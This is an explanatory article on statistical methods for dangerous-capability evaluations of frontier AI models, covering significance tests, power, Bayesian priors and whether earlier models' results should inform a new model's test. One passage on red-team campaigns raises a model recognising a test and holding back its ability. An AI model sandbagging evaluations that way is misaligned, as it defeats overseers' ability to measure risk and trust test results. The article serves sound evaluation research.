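# Significance tests for dangerous AI capabilities and the use of evidence from earlier models

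## Capability tests and the statistics they use

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests before release, and outside evaluators sometimes do too. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that they are now part of companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

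*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on causing a specified harm. A high score alone does not show this. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment well without supplying centrifuges or fissile material.

The tests differ a good deal in cost and in how long they take. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its members, who belong to the industry, describes cheap comparisons of a new model with earlier ones on standard question sets. It also describes tests for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory work, and simulations of a long stretch of an attack, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. Large studies with human subjects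 can take months to plan, run and analyse, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026).

The results matter because they are used to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve developers with published policies, nine of which set such thresholds. When a model crosses one, the policies generally call for barriers against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy). Most also provide for halting release if those protections are not ready.

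Writing the threshold down beforehand removes the temptation to move it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the European code, providers choose how much risk they will accept but must define it in advance, so they cannot loosen it as a release decision approaches.

Evaluators must turn a threshold written in words into a task and a success rate before they can test it statistically. For example, METR quotes a threshold from a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. It concerns the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Choosing a task and success rate to represent that ability requires judgement, which is at least as open to dispute as the arithmetic that follows.

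Developers need to repeat these tests because each new model, or large update to an old one, may have crossed a capability threshold that the previous one had not. Many policies therefore require fresh tests after a material gain in performance or after a set number of months. Evaluators tend to reuse the same or similar tasks so that they can compare models. A developer testing its fifth model may well have results from four earlier ones, and must decide whether and how to use them.

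### A test with 29 trials

Suppose a model attempts a hazardous task repeatedly, starting afresh each time, and counts as dangerous if its true success rate is at least 10%. The 10% threshold is only illustrative, and almost anyone would want a lower one for a task where success could cause mass casualties. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that for a given true success rate, the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the probability of success on the next.

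The evaluator can't observe a model's true success rate, only how many times it succeeds in testing. A model with a 10% success rate will fail twenty attempts in a row about 12% of the time by chance. A significance test is a rule for deciding how much to allow for chance. It starts with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the evaluator keeps unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis, called the null of danger, is that the model is dangerous, with a success rate of 10% or more. The evaluator then picks a significance level, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, conventionally 5%. A fixed-level test uses the same significance level regardless of what anyone knew beforehand.

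A model with a success rate of exactly 10% fails all of n independent trials with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 trials and 0.047 for 29. If a model has no successes in 29 trials, the evaluator can therefore reject at the 5% level the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous, and the model passes. The evaluator only needs to calculate the probability for a 10% rate, because models with higher rates are even less likely to fail every trial (at a 20% rate, the probability for 29 trials is about 0.15%).

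The p-value of the result is 0.047. This is the probability, if the null is true, of data at least as unfavourable to the null as the data observed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for lower thresholds and finds that 299 clean trials are needed for a harm rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is three divided by the rate.

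The 29-trial test allows no successes. An evaluator who wants to allow one can plan 46 trials instead, because a model at the 10% line has a 0.048 probability of succeeding at most once in 46 trials. The evaluator must choose this plan before testing begins. If the evaluator runs 29 trials, sees one success, and only then extends the run to 46, a dangerous model can pass with either no successes in the first 29 trials or one in all 46, and the error rate at the line rises to about 7.2%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about its own rules for tests without successes. Anyone who chooses the counts or the passing mark after seeing responses must recalculate the error rate for the combined procedure.

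A test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is the rejection of a true null, and the significance level caps its probability. A type II error is the failure to reject a false null. Power is the probability that the test rejects its null when the null is false by a stated amount, and "by a stated amount" does real work in that definition, as the chances of passing show:

| True success rate | Passes with 0 successes in 29 | Passes with at most 1 success in 46 |
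|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 75% | 92% |
| 5% | 23% | 32% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 0.15% | 0.04% |

A model with a true rate of 1%, a tenth of the limit, passes the 29-trial test about 75% of the time (0.99²⁹ = 0.747) and is held back the other 25%. The extra 17 trials reduce its chance of being held back to about one in thirteen. They help much less for a model with a true rate of 5%, which is safe by the example's definition but still fails about two times in three.

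### Two nulls, opposite errors

Nothing obliges the evaluator to start from danger. Under the null of safety, the assumption is that the model's rate lies below 10%, and the data have to show otherwise. With the same 29 trials and the same 5% level, the evaluator can now reject only after seven or more successes. (Six or more would turn up 6.4% of the time in a model right at the line.)

The meaning of type I and type II errors depends on the null hypothesis. If the null is that a model is dangerous, a type I error passes a dangerous model and a type II error holds back a safe one. If the null is that the model is safe, the errors are reversed. Both conventions are in use. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which deals with certifying language models when the judge marking their answers makes mistakes, defines a type I error as certifying an unreliable model. Vaccaro and colleagues, who study how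 much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, treat missing a dangerous model as a false negative, or type II error. A reader therefore needs to know the null to interpret a claim that someone "controlled type I error at 5%".

An intermediate result, from one to six successes in 29 trials, rejects neither the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous nor the null that it is safe. Evaluators with the same data will therefore keep treating the model as dangerous or safe depending on which null they chose.

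Failing to reject the null of safety therefore does not show that a model is safe. With 29 trials, rejection takes seven successes. A model with a true rate of 20%, twice the limit, reaches seven only 36% of the time, so the test misses it 64% of the time. With five trials, where rejection takes three successes, the miss rate is 94%. So an evaluator can make a reassuring "no significant evidence of danger" more likely by running fewer trials. Running fewer trials does not help a model pass under the null of danger, which cannot be rejected with fewer than 29.

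The usual remedy is to require high statistical power. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power at the 5% level to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In the running example, this takes about 140 trials if that effect is a rate of 20%. They also want equivalence tests in place of claims of "no significant difference". An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and rejects it only if the data show that the effect lies within bounds the researchers set beforehand. For safety purposes, this assumption is the same as the null of danger, stated in the terms of behavioural science.

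People outside statistics debate the same choice in terms of who bears the burden of proof. *Taking control* (2023), an advocacy paper on extinction risk, proposes that developers above a certain level of computing power should have to show that their systems are safe, and argues that company frameworks built on dangerous-capability evaluations reverse that burden. This criticism applies to frameworks that start from the null hypothesis that a system is safe, but not to all capability tests. The 29-trial test, for example, leaves the burden with the developer.

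### What the 5% refers to

The 5% means that if many models were exactly at the 10% threshold and each took the 29-trial test, about one in twenty would pass. A model that has passed does not necessarily have a 5% chance of being dangerous, because that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test.

Statisticians call the probability before the new data the prior and the probability after it the posterior. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is safe. This calculation and a significance test set different standards for the same clean record. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5% and finds that 138 clean trials halve the odds of the higher rate, while 458 cut them to a tenth. A significance test needs 299 clean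 trials to keep the probability of false certification under 5%, regardless of how likely the higher rate seemed beforehand.

Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided a task for AI agents into four milestones and ran each of two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from the start of every milestone. Both models failed every time. Using a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, they put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task in a single attempt below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who reanalysed the results, note that such a limit describes the posterior and does not cap how often the procedure errs for a model with a given true success rate. A uniform prior also leaves out how earlier models performed on the task.

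### What a clean record leaves open

Real trials are rarely fully independent. Evaluators often build test prompts from a few templates, so a model that fails one prompt in a family tends to fail the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this but warns that it is approximate. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the effective number of trials is the nominal number divided by 1.9. Twenty-nine trials would then count as roughly fifteen, which is far too few to pass a model at the 5% level. By the same reasoning, a hundred probes from an expert who adjusts each one in response to the last count as a single trial.

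Risk also depends on the number of attempts. Someone who can run a model with a 1% success rate a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. How quickly the risk grows depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate this effect for the forty failures in the Gemini record. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempted steps, but that limit falls to 10 steps if the agent keeps its progress.

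Critics worry most that a test measures only what a model does under a particular elicitation, the effort to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in a cybersecurity benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. The first figure is below a 10% threshold and the second is far above it, and no number of extra trials with the old set-up would have revealed the difference. The paper concludes that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, never upper ones. In the running example, "a true rate below 10%" therefore applies only to the elicitation used.

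### Should the last model's score count?

An evaluator may also know the previous model's score on the same task. A score of 0 successes in 20 trials would not settle much alone, because its p-value against the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous is 0.12, too high for the previous model to have passed. Nor would a score of 2 in 20, which is an observed rate of exactly 10%. Still, almost everyone would feel differently about the new model in the two cases. Should the previous model's score change the 5% significance level and the 29 trials?

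Evaluators disagree about whether an earlier model's results should change the number of trials a new model needs. Some would test each model alone and require 29 clean trials from the new model, whatever its predecessor did. Others would count the earlier evidence, so that a predecessor's result of 0 in 20 would shorten the test and 2 in 20 would lengthen it. A third group would reserve formal tests for a few hypotheses fixed in advance and treat all other results, from both old and new models, as exploratory evidence. A fourth would apply the 5% significance level to the whole series of releases. Each model would then get only a share of the 5% and would generally have to pass more than 29 trials, even if its predecessor had a clean record.

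## The case for testing each model alone at a fixed level

Suppose the previous model failed all 20 of its trials on the hazardous task, and the new model has done the same. An evaluator who tests each model alone clears neither model, because 20 trials without a success are too few and the evaluator does not combine the two records. Forty such trials from one model would have been more than enough. Critics say this wastes data, but defenders accept the loss because it keeps the error rate from depending on anyone's opinion of the model.

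The approach goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who gave significance tests a firmer basis in 1933. They treated a test as a rule chosen before the data arrive. Deborah Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), describes its parts: two hypotheses that together cover every possible value of the unknown quantity, and a cut-off beyond which the data count against the null. Anyone who knows these parts can calculate how often the rule goes wrong. The 29-trial test has the same 4.7% error rate whether the developer thinks the model is harmless or suspects it is dangerous. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing the reliability of AI agents, proves more generally that if an agent falls short of the required standard, a pass rule based on an exact confidence interval passes it with at most the chosen probability.

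An outsider can check such a verdict with little more than the number of trials, the number of successes and the threshold. Levy and Perl (2026) build a certification scheme on this kind of check in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, which is a value judgement, and a statistical test then determines whether the system can be certified against that limit. Because the limit is public, a second test against it either confirms the certificate or defeats it. The method covers a system's own errors, such as those of an automatic braking system, but not deliberate attacks, so it would need considerable adaptation for dangerous capabilities. Separating the value judgement from the test is useful anywhere, though. A posterior probability is harder to check in this way, since an outsider who repeats the trials and gets a different posterior may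 have started from a different prior.

A rule fixed beforehand also prevents the developer's beliefs about a result from changing the verdict. A developer with a launch date will find it easy to believe that a single success in 29 trials was a fluke, and may even be right.

### Severity

Mayo accepts that a rule's low error rate over many uses is not by itself a reason to believe something about the particular model being tested, and she adds a requirement she calls severity. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and if, with high probability, the claim would have done less well on the test had it been false. In her blog post *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), she suggests that people who audit AI methods already reason this way, rather than by updating probabilities.

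If a model fails all 29 trials, the claim that its true success rate is below 10% has a severity of about 95%, because a model with a 10% success rate would have succeeded at least once with that probability. The severity is only 77% for the claim that the rate is below 5%, and 25% for the claim that it is below 1%. The result therefore supports the first claim well but the last hardly at all.

Severity also helps with intermediate results, where evaluators with opposite nulls each keep their starting assumption. Suppose a model succeeds three times in 29. The severity is then 86% for "below 20%" and 82% for "above 5%", but only 33% for "below 10%". Mayo points out that swapping the two hypotheses doesn't change these severities. The evaluators may still act differently, but they can agree that the rate probably isn't tiny or very high, and that the test hasn't shown whether it is above or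 below the threshold.

All these percentages hold only if the elicitation was good enough to bring out the capability. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the evaluator runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and reports how often the procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate.

### The quarrel with Bayes factors

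The main rival measure of evidence is the Bayes factor, which is the same as the likelihood ratio when each hypothesis specifies a single success rate. In her article, Mayo argues against van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who recommend Bayes factors for severe testing. Both sides agree that a Bayes factor depends only on the observed data, and not on what the researcher would have done if the data had come out differently. Her opponents think this is right, but Mayo thinks it removes the protection that tests are meant to provide.

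The problem is clearest with stopping rules. Suppose an evaluator plans to extend the 29-trial test, if needed, to 46 trials with one success allowed, then to 61 with two and 76 with three. Each plan alone has an error rate below 5%, but together they pass a model at the line 10.3% of the time. In the extreme case, which Mayo takes from the statistician L. J. Savage, a researcher who keeps sampling until the result looks significant is certain to reject a true null eventually. Yet the Bayes factor for three successes in 76 trials is the same whether the evaluator planned 76 trials from the start or reached that number by repeatedly extending the test.

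Choosing which result to report does similar damage. If an evaluator tries five prompt formats with 29 trials each, a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 21% chance of recording no successes in at least one format. Considered alone, that result has the same Bayes factor as the same result from a single test. A Bayesian might answer that a suspicious reader can give the conclusion a low prior probability. Mayo replies that the problem is the weakness of the test, not how believable the conclusion was.

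Mayo also objects that the two hypotheses compared need not cover all the possibilities. Suppose an evaluator compares a success rate of 1% with one of 50%, and the model succeeds three times in 29. The Bayes factor favours 1% by more than 400 to one, which counts as "extreme evidence" on the usual scale. But the model succeeded in 10.3% of its trials, and a true rate of 10% fits the data 84 times better than 1% does. A sensible Bayesian would avoid this problem by spreading the prior over the whole range of rates. As Mayo herself recognises, the example counts against careless comparisons of two hypotheses, not against Bayesian inference in general.

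The first two complaints also have limits. If the evaluator fixes two single rates in advance and one of them is true, the probability that the data will ever favour the false one by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c. Mayo acknowledges a bound of this kind but considers the case too narrow to be much use. An evaluator who reports all five prompt formats gives a Bayesian everything needed for a fair analysis, and hiding four of them would ruin a p-value just as thoroughly. But the fixed-level approach has a standard procedure for exposing the omission, because it requires the evaluator to state the plan, which an outsider can compare with what happened. This matters more when the people running the test also want to release the model.

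Evaluators can still look at results as they come in if they use a rule designed for it. For example, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can check the limit after every trial and stop when it is low enough, and the error guarantee still holds.

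### Tests too small for their claims

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Neyman–Pearson approach to claims that a dangerous capability is absent. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. Their one-sided test determines when an evaluator who sees k successes in n independent trials may conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold p₀. They also derive power curves, which show how likely the test is to reach that conclusion for each possible true rate, and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

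When they applied these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Phuong and colleagues recorded ten runs without a success for each Gemini model at each milestone. That result has a p-value of 0.35 against a success rate of 10%, so ten runs could not have excluded that rate whatever the model did. The mistake is to treat a failure to reject the null hypothesis of safety as a rejection of the null hypothesis of danger.

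A developer can avoid this by calculating the model's chance of passing before the test. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying the error rates of machine-learning systems, gives an exact formula for this chance, which falls sharply as the model's true rate approaches the limit. With a 10% limit and a 5% significance level, a model with a true rate of 1% needs 46 trials to have at least an 80% chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 5% needs about 180, and one at 8% needs roughly 1,300. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability works well for weak models but deserves less confidence as test results approach the threshold.

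The true rate in this calculation must be either a guess made before testing or a target the evaluator chooses for its practical importance. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) warns medical researchers against computing power from the result they observed. Power computed that way is only the p-value in another form. A result with a p-value exactly equal to the significance level always yields an "observed power" of 50%, whatever the size of the study.

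Kaur's audit of eight public safety benchmarks supports judging each model against a fixed line. These benchmarks mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. At a harm rate of 1%, the benchmarks have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Seven of the eight do have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of falsely certifying a 1% rate below 5%. So a benchmark can be large enough to test a new model by itself but far too small to show that it is safer than the last one.

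### Rates that no affordable test can reach

Even the single-model test fails for rarer harms, and Kaur proves two theorems about when this happens. Let p be the harm rate of a dangerous model, and suppose an acceptable model has half that rate. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio of the dangerous rate to the acceptable one is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np/2) for small p. The evaluator therefore needs about 1.39/p clean trials even to halve the odds that the model is dangerous.

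Now suppose the evaluator can afford at most N trials. A clean record can halve the odds only if p is above about 1.39/N. The first theorem covers rates above this boundary: some affordable number of clean trials is enough, and the evaluator can calculate it before starting. The second covers rates below it: no clean record within the budget will do, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials, the boundary lies at about 1.4 in 100,000. (In the general form, the 1.39 becomes −ln τ/(1 − r), where τ is the factor by which the odds must shrink and r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous one.)

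A significance test has the same limitation and reaches it slightly sooner. At the 5% level, 100,000 trials with no harmful outputs rule out only rates above roughly 3 in 100,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a model has a 37% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 100,000 trials.

The theorems assume that the trials are roughly independent, that the budget is a real ceiling, and that the rule for scoring an output as harmful stays fixed. An evaluator can sometimes change these conditions. A stricter rule, such as one that counts borderline answers as harmful, raises the measured rate and may lift a category above the boundary. Better elicitation can help much more. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign (a sustained attempt by experts to draw out the harm) that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger to a ninth,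 as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Both success rates are illustrative, and the evaluator would have to measure the rate for dangerous models with a positive control. If the model under test recognises the test and holds back where the reference model did not, the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category lies below the boundary, because the rates are disputed and largely unmeasured. If one does, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks in that category and rely on other kinds of evidence. Evidence from earlier models would help little. Even if five models had each taken 100,000 trials, and an evaluator could justify treating them as one model, the boundary would fall only by a factor of five.

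The second theorem is a reason to work out, before the test, how much evidence a clean result would provide. It isn't a reason to prefer fixed-level tests to Bayesian ones, since it concerns the likelihood ratio that a Bayesian would use. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who insists on taking danger as the null hypothesis at very low rates, because no model could pass, however safe it was.

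### One level for every danger

The main objection to a fixed level is that it treats plausible and implausible dangers alike. Suppose half of all new models have one hazardous ability, and only one in a hundred has another. In each case, models with the ability succeed on 10% of trials and the others on 1%. Among models that pass the 29-trial test, about one in 17 is dangerous in the first case and about one in 1,600 in the second. The test also holds back a quarter of the safe models in both cases, and in the second case safe models make up 96% of those held back. An evaluator who knows which case applies, perhaps because four earlier models showed no trace of the ability, seems to ignore important evidence by using the same level for both.

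Defenders can reply that this knowledge belongs in the plan. If earlier models came close to the threshold, the evaluator can require a 1% significance level, which takes 44 clean trials. If the danger seems remote, the evaluator can accept a 20% level, which takes 16. An earlier model's score also provides the guess at the true rate needed for a power calculation, and it can show that an old task has become too easy or that a new one deserves attention. Kaur wants developers to register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before any release decision. Once the trials begin, the evaluator applies the registered rule to the result without considering earlier models again.

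Anyone who gives this reply concedes a lot to the critics. An evaluator who sets the level at 1% for one danger and 20% for another because of what earlier models did is no longer running a fixed-level test in the strict sense. Two models with identical records can now get different verdicts because their predecessors differed, which is what the critics wanted.

In simple cases the two approaches even give identical decisions. Suppose a Bayesian runs 29 trials, compares a 10% success rate with a 1% rate, and passes the model if the posterior probability of the higher rate is below 10%. Starting from even odds, the model passes only if it has no successes, and a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing. If the prior probability of the higher rate is 10%, a model with one success also passes, and that chance rises to 19.9%. An evaluator who set the significance level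 at 20% because the previous model looked weak would pass and hold back the same models as the Bayesian with the 10% prior.

Kaur's own framework contains a similar concession. The strength of evidence it requires depends on the prior odds of danger and on how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and the odds of danger start even, the evaluator needs 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%. If the odds instead start at one to a hundred, the formula requires no trials at all. A defender of fixed levels would call that a good reason to exclude priors from the verdict, since a developer's confidence could replace the test entirely. A critic would reply that the test has little value if the odds really are one to a hundred.

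The remaining case for testing each model alone is mostly that the evaluator declares the error rate before the data come in, so an outsider can see how lenient the test was and hold the evaluator to that rate. But a developer usually has the predecessor's results when it writes the plan, and can interpret them favorably when it chooses the error rate. Registering the plan lets outsiders see that choice but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. A public authority that sets the limit, as in Levy and Perl's scheme, would take part of the choice away from the developer, but would then have to decide how much weight to give the earlier models.

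## The case for counting evidence from earlier models

People deciding whether to release a model that has passed its test usually want to know how likely it is to be dangerous anyway. They can't work that out from the 5% significance level alone, which is the main argument for counting results from earlier models.

Suppose evaluators test 10,000 models with a 5% significance level and 80% power, and the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. If 100 of the models are dangerous, about 5 of them pass, along with 7,920 of the 9,900 safe ones, so 0.06% of the passing models are dangerous. If 5,000 are dangerous, 250 dangerous and 4,000 safe models pass, so 5.9% of the passing models are dangerous. If 9,000 are dangerous, 450 dangerous and 800 safe models pass, and the share is 36%.

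Bayes' theorem gives the same results in general form. With π for the prior probability that a model is dangerous,

P(dangerous | pass) = 0.05π / [0.05π + 0.80(1 − π)].

A pass divides the odds of danger by 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05), wherever they started. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is therefore below 5% only if the prior probability of danger was below about 46%. The same problem comes up wherever people screen for something. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on tools for spotting AI-written text, argues that nobody can interpret a detector's score without assuming how common violations are.

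An earlier model's results are often the best guide to π. A developer whose last model succeeded in 2 of 20 trials can hardly start with π at 1%. On this view, an evaluator who ignores the old result will be too lenient if the last model was close to the threshold and too strict if it was far below.

The formula is incomplete because a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing only if it is exactly at the threshold. In the 29-trial test, a model with a true success rate of 20% passes just 0.15% of the time. If nine in ten models had a 20% success rate and the rest had a 1% rate, fewer than 2% of the passing models would be dangerous, rather than 36%. The evaluator therefore needs some prior estimate of how likely each success rate is, not just a single prior probability of danger.

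### A prior made from the last model's trials

The usual way to express such a view about a success rate p is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). The evaluator chooses a and b to describe what they knew before the test. Each success then adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

The uniform prior has a = 1 and b = 1. After 29 trials without a success, b is 30, and the probability that the rate exceeds 10% is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. The p-value for the same trials is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The two numbers are close because the p-value equals the probability a Bayesian would get from a prior with a = 1 and b = 0, and the uniform prior adds only one imaginary trial without a success.

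They still answer different questions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) makes the same point about software that has passed every test.

The statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger argued in 1987 that p-values and posterior probabilities can often be reconciled when the question is one-sided, meaning it asks whether a quantity lies above or below a threshold. The best-known disagreements between the two measures arise when the null hypothesis is a single exact value. Capability thresholds are one-sided, so an evaluator who switches from p-values to a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior needs only one fewer clean trial, 28 instead of 29. The two camps disagree much more about informative priors than about Bayesian methods in general.

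The predecessor's record makes the prior informative. At full weight, the evaluator treats its 20 trials as if the new model had taken them. If the predecessor had no successes, the prior has a = 1 and b = 21. After 29 trials of the new model with no successes, the probability that its rate exceeds 10% is 0.5%, and 8 such trials are enough to bring that probability to 5% or below. If the predecessor succeeded twice, the prior has a = 3 and b = 19. The probability after 29 trials with no successes is then 11%, and the evaluator needs 40 to bring it to 5% or below. Borrowing evidence can therefore make a test stricter as well as more lenient, although critics of borrowing mostly worry about leniency.

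The prior built from the predecessor's 2 successes in 20 trials requires more clean trials than the uniform prior, even though it gives a lower probability that the rate is above 10% (65% rather than 90%). Most of that probability under the uniform prior comes from much higher rates, such as 40% or 70%, which a handful of clean trials practically rules out. The predecessor's results concentrate the probability just above 10%, where a model can easily pass a short test by luck.

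### Giving the old record less than full weight

Few people would treat two different models as one. The power prior, a method that biostatisticians use to bring old clinical trials into new ones, reduces the influence of the old data. In the definition that Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, give,

posterior ∝ L(new data) × L(old data)^ξ × initial prior,

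where L is the likelihood and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the evaluator ignores the old data, and at 1 the old trials count as much as new ones. For counts of successes the effect is simple: at half weight, 2 in 20 counts as 1 in 10.

Starting from a uniform prior and aiming for a posterior probability of danger of at most 5%, the evaluator gets the following requirements:

| Predecessor's record and weight | Clean trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 10% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
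|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 28 | 5.2% | 75% |
| 0 in 20, half weight | 18 | 15% | 83% |
| 0 in 20, full weight | 8 | 43% | 92% |
| 2 in 20, half weight | 35 | 2.5% | 70% |
| 2 in 20, full weight | 40 | 1.5% | 67% |

The third row shows the strongest objection to borrowing. An evaluator who gives full weight to a clean predecessor passes a model at the threshold 43% of the time. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in their review of borrowing methods, *From priors to performance*, that careless use of old data raises the type I error rate in this way when old and new data conflict. A better choice of weight can't remove the problem, because any rule that passes a model after fewer than 29 clean trials will pass a model at the threshold more than 5% of the time.

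A Bayesian can accept the 43% and still defend the rule. If the prior correctly describes the success rates of successors to such predecessors, only 11% of these successors are above the threshold, and 4.7% of those that pass after 8 clean trials are above it. This guarantee holds on average over successors, so it doesn't protect against a particular successor that has made a large jump. An evaluator who wants protection for every possible success rate has to give up the saving in trials.

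Several methods try to set the weight from the data. Chen and colleagues describe the normalised power prior, which gives the weight ξ its own prior, so ξ tends to fall when the old and new data disagree. Commensurate priors centre the new model's parameter on the old model's and estimate how similar the two are. A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior from the old data with a vague one, and the new data update the weight on each.

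For example, the evaluator might give half the weight to the prior built from the old record of 0 successes in 20 trials and half to the uniform prior. The new model then needs 13 trials without a success. If it has no successes, the weight on the old record rises from 50% to 90%. If it succeeds 3 times, that weight falls to 31% and the evaluator relies mostly on the new results.

Robust methods reliably detect a new model that is obviously different from its predecessor, but they are much less reliable at detecting a dangerous model that happens to record no successes. A model at the 10% threshold has a 25% chance of getting through 13 trials without a success, and its record would then appear to agree with the predecessor's. The evaluator would therefore borrow more heavily from the earlier evidence when borrowing is a mistake.

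### Learning from a whole family

With several earlier models, the evaluator can estimate how much models differ. In a hierarchical model, each AI model has its own success rate, and these rates come from a common distribution. The estimate for any one model then moves part of the way towards the group average, which is called partial pooling. How far it moves depends on how much the rates vary between models, and Chen and colleagues advise paying most attention to the assumptions about that variation. Three or four predecessors provide little evidence about it, so the estimate then depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes.

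The prior that such an analysis implies for the next model is called the "meta-analytic predictive prior". According to Chen and colleagues, an analyst can specify it completely before seeing any current data, which makes it useful for submissions to regulators. This partly answers the complaint that a developer can adjust the prior to suit its launch date, since an outsider can check the calculation and when the developer fixed the prior. The developer can still choose which earlier models to include.

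In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute apply hierarchical statistical models to AI evaluation. These models use results from one test to help estimate performance on related tests, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Their software handles repeated attempts at the same question, questions grouped by subject, and several AI models that took the same tests. They designed it for small samples, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because one task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

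They also object to basing verdicts on a single observed score, and want developers to use the probability that the true rate has crossed the danger line instead. If that line is 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. A confidence interval would express some of the same uncertainty, so this objection alone doesn't show that developers should use Bayesian methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary adds that the method coped with a benchmark on which models always solved some tasks and never solved others, which matters because records with no successes are common for dangerous capabilities. However, the demonstrations used public benchmarks to compare models or settings with each other, and did not test whether an older model's results improve a verdict on its successor.

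Partial pooling could give a badly wrong verdict on whether a new model is dangerous. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true success rate exceeds 10%. It succeeds in 5 of 20 trials, and the record of earlier models in its family counts as 50 trials with an average success rate of 2%. A test at the 5% level on the new data alone would reject the null hypothesis that the model is safe (p = 0.043). With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is 98.6%. With the family's prior, that probability drops to 30%, and the estimated rate drops from 25% to 8.6%. Pooling improves estimates when extreme results are mostly noise, but a frontier model that does better than all its predecessors may actually be more capable, since its developer was probably trying to make it so.

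In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) directly tested the use of an older version's results, but only in a simulation. Their method, Bayes@N, estimates a model's success rate from N trials on each question. With a uniform prior, it ranks models in the same order as their average scores. An evaluator can also use D trials per question from an earlier version as a prior.

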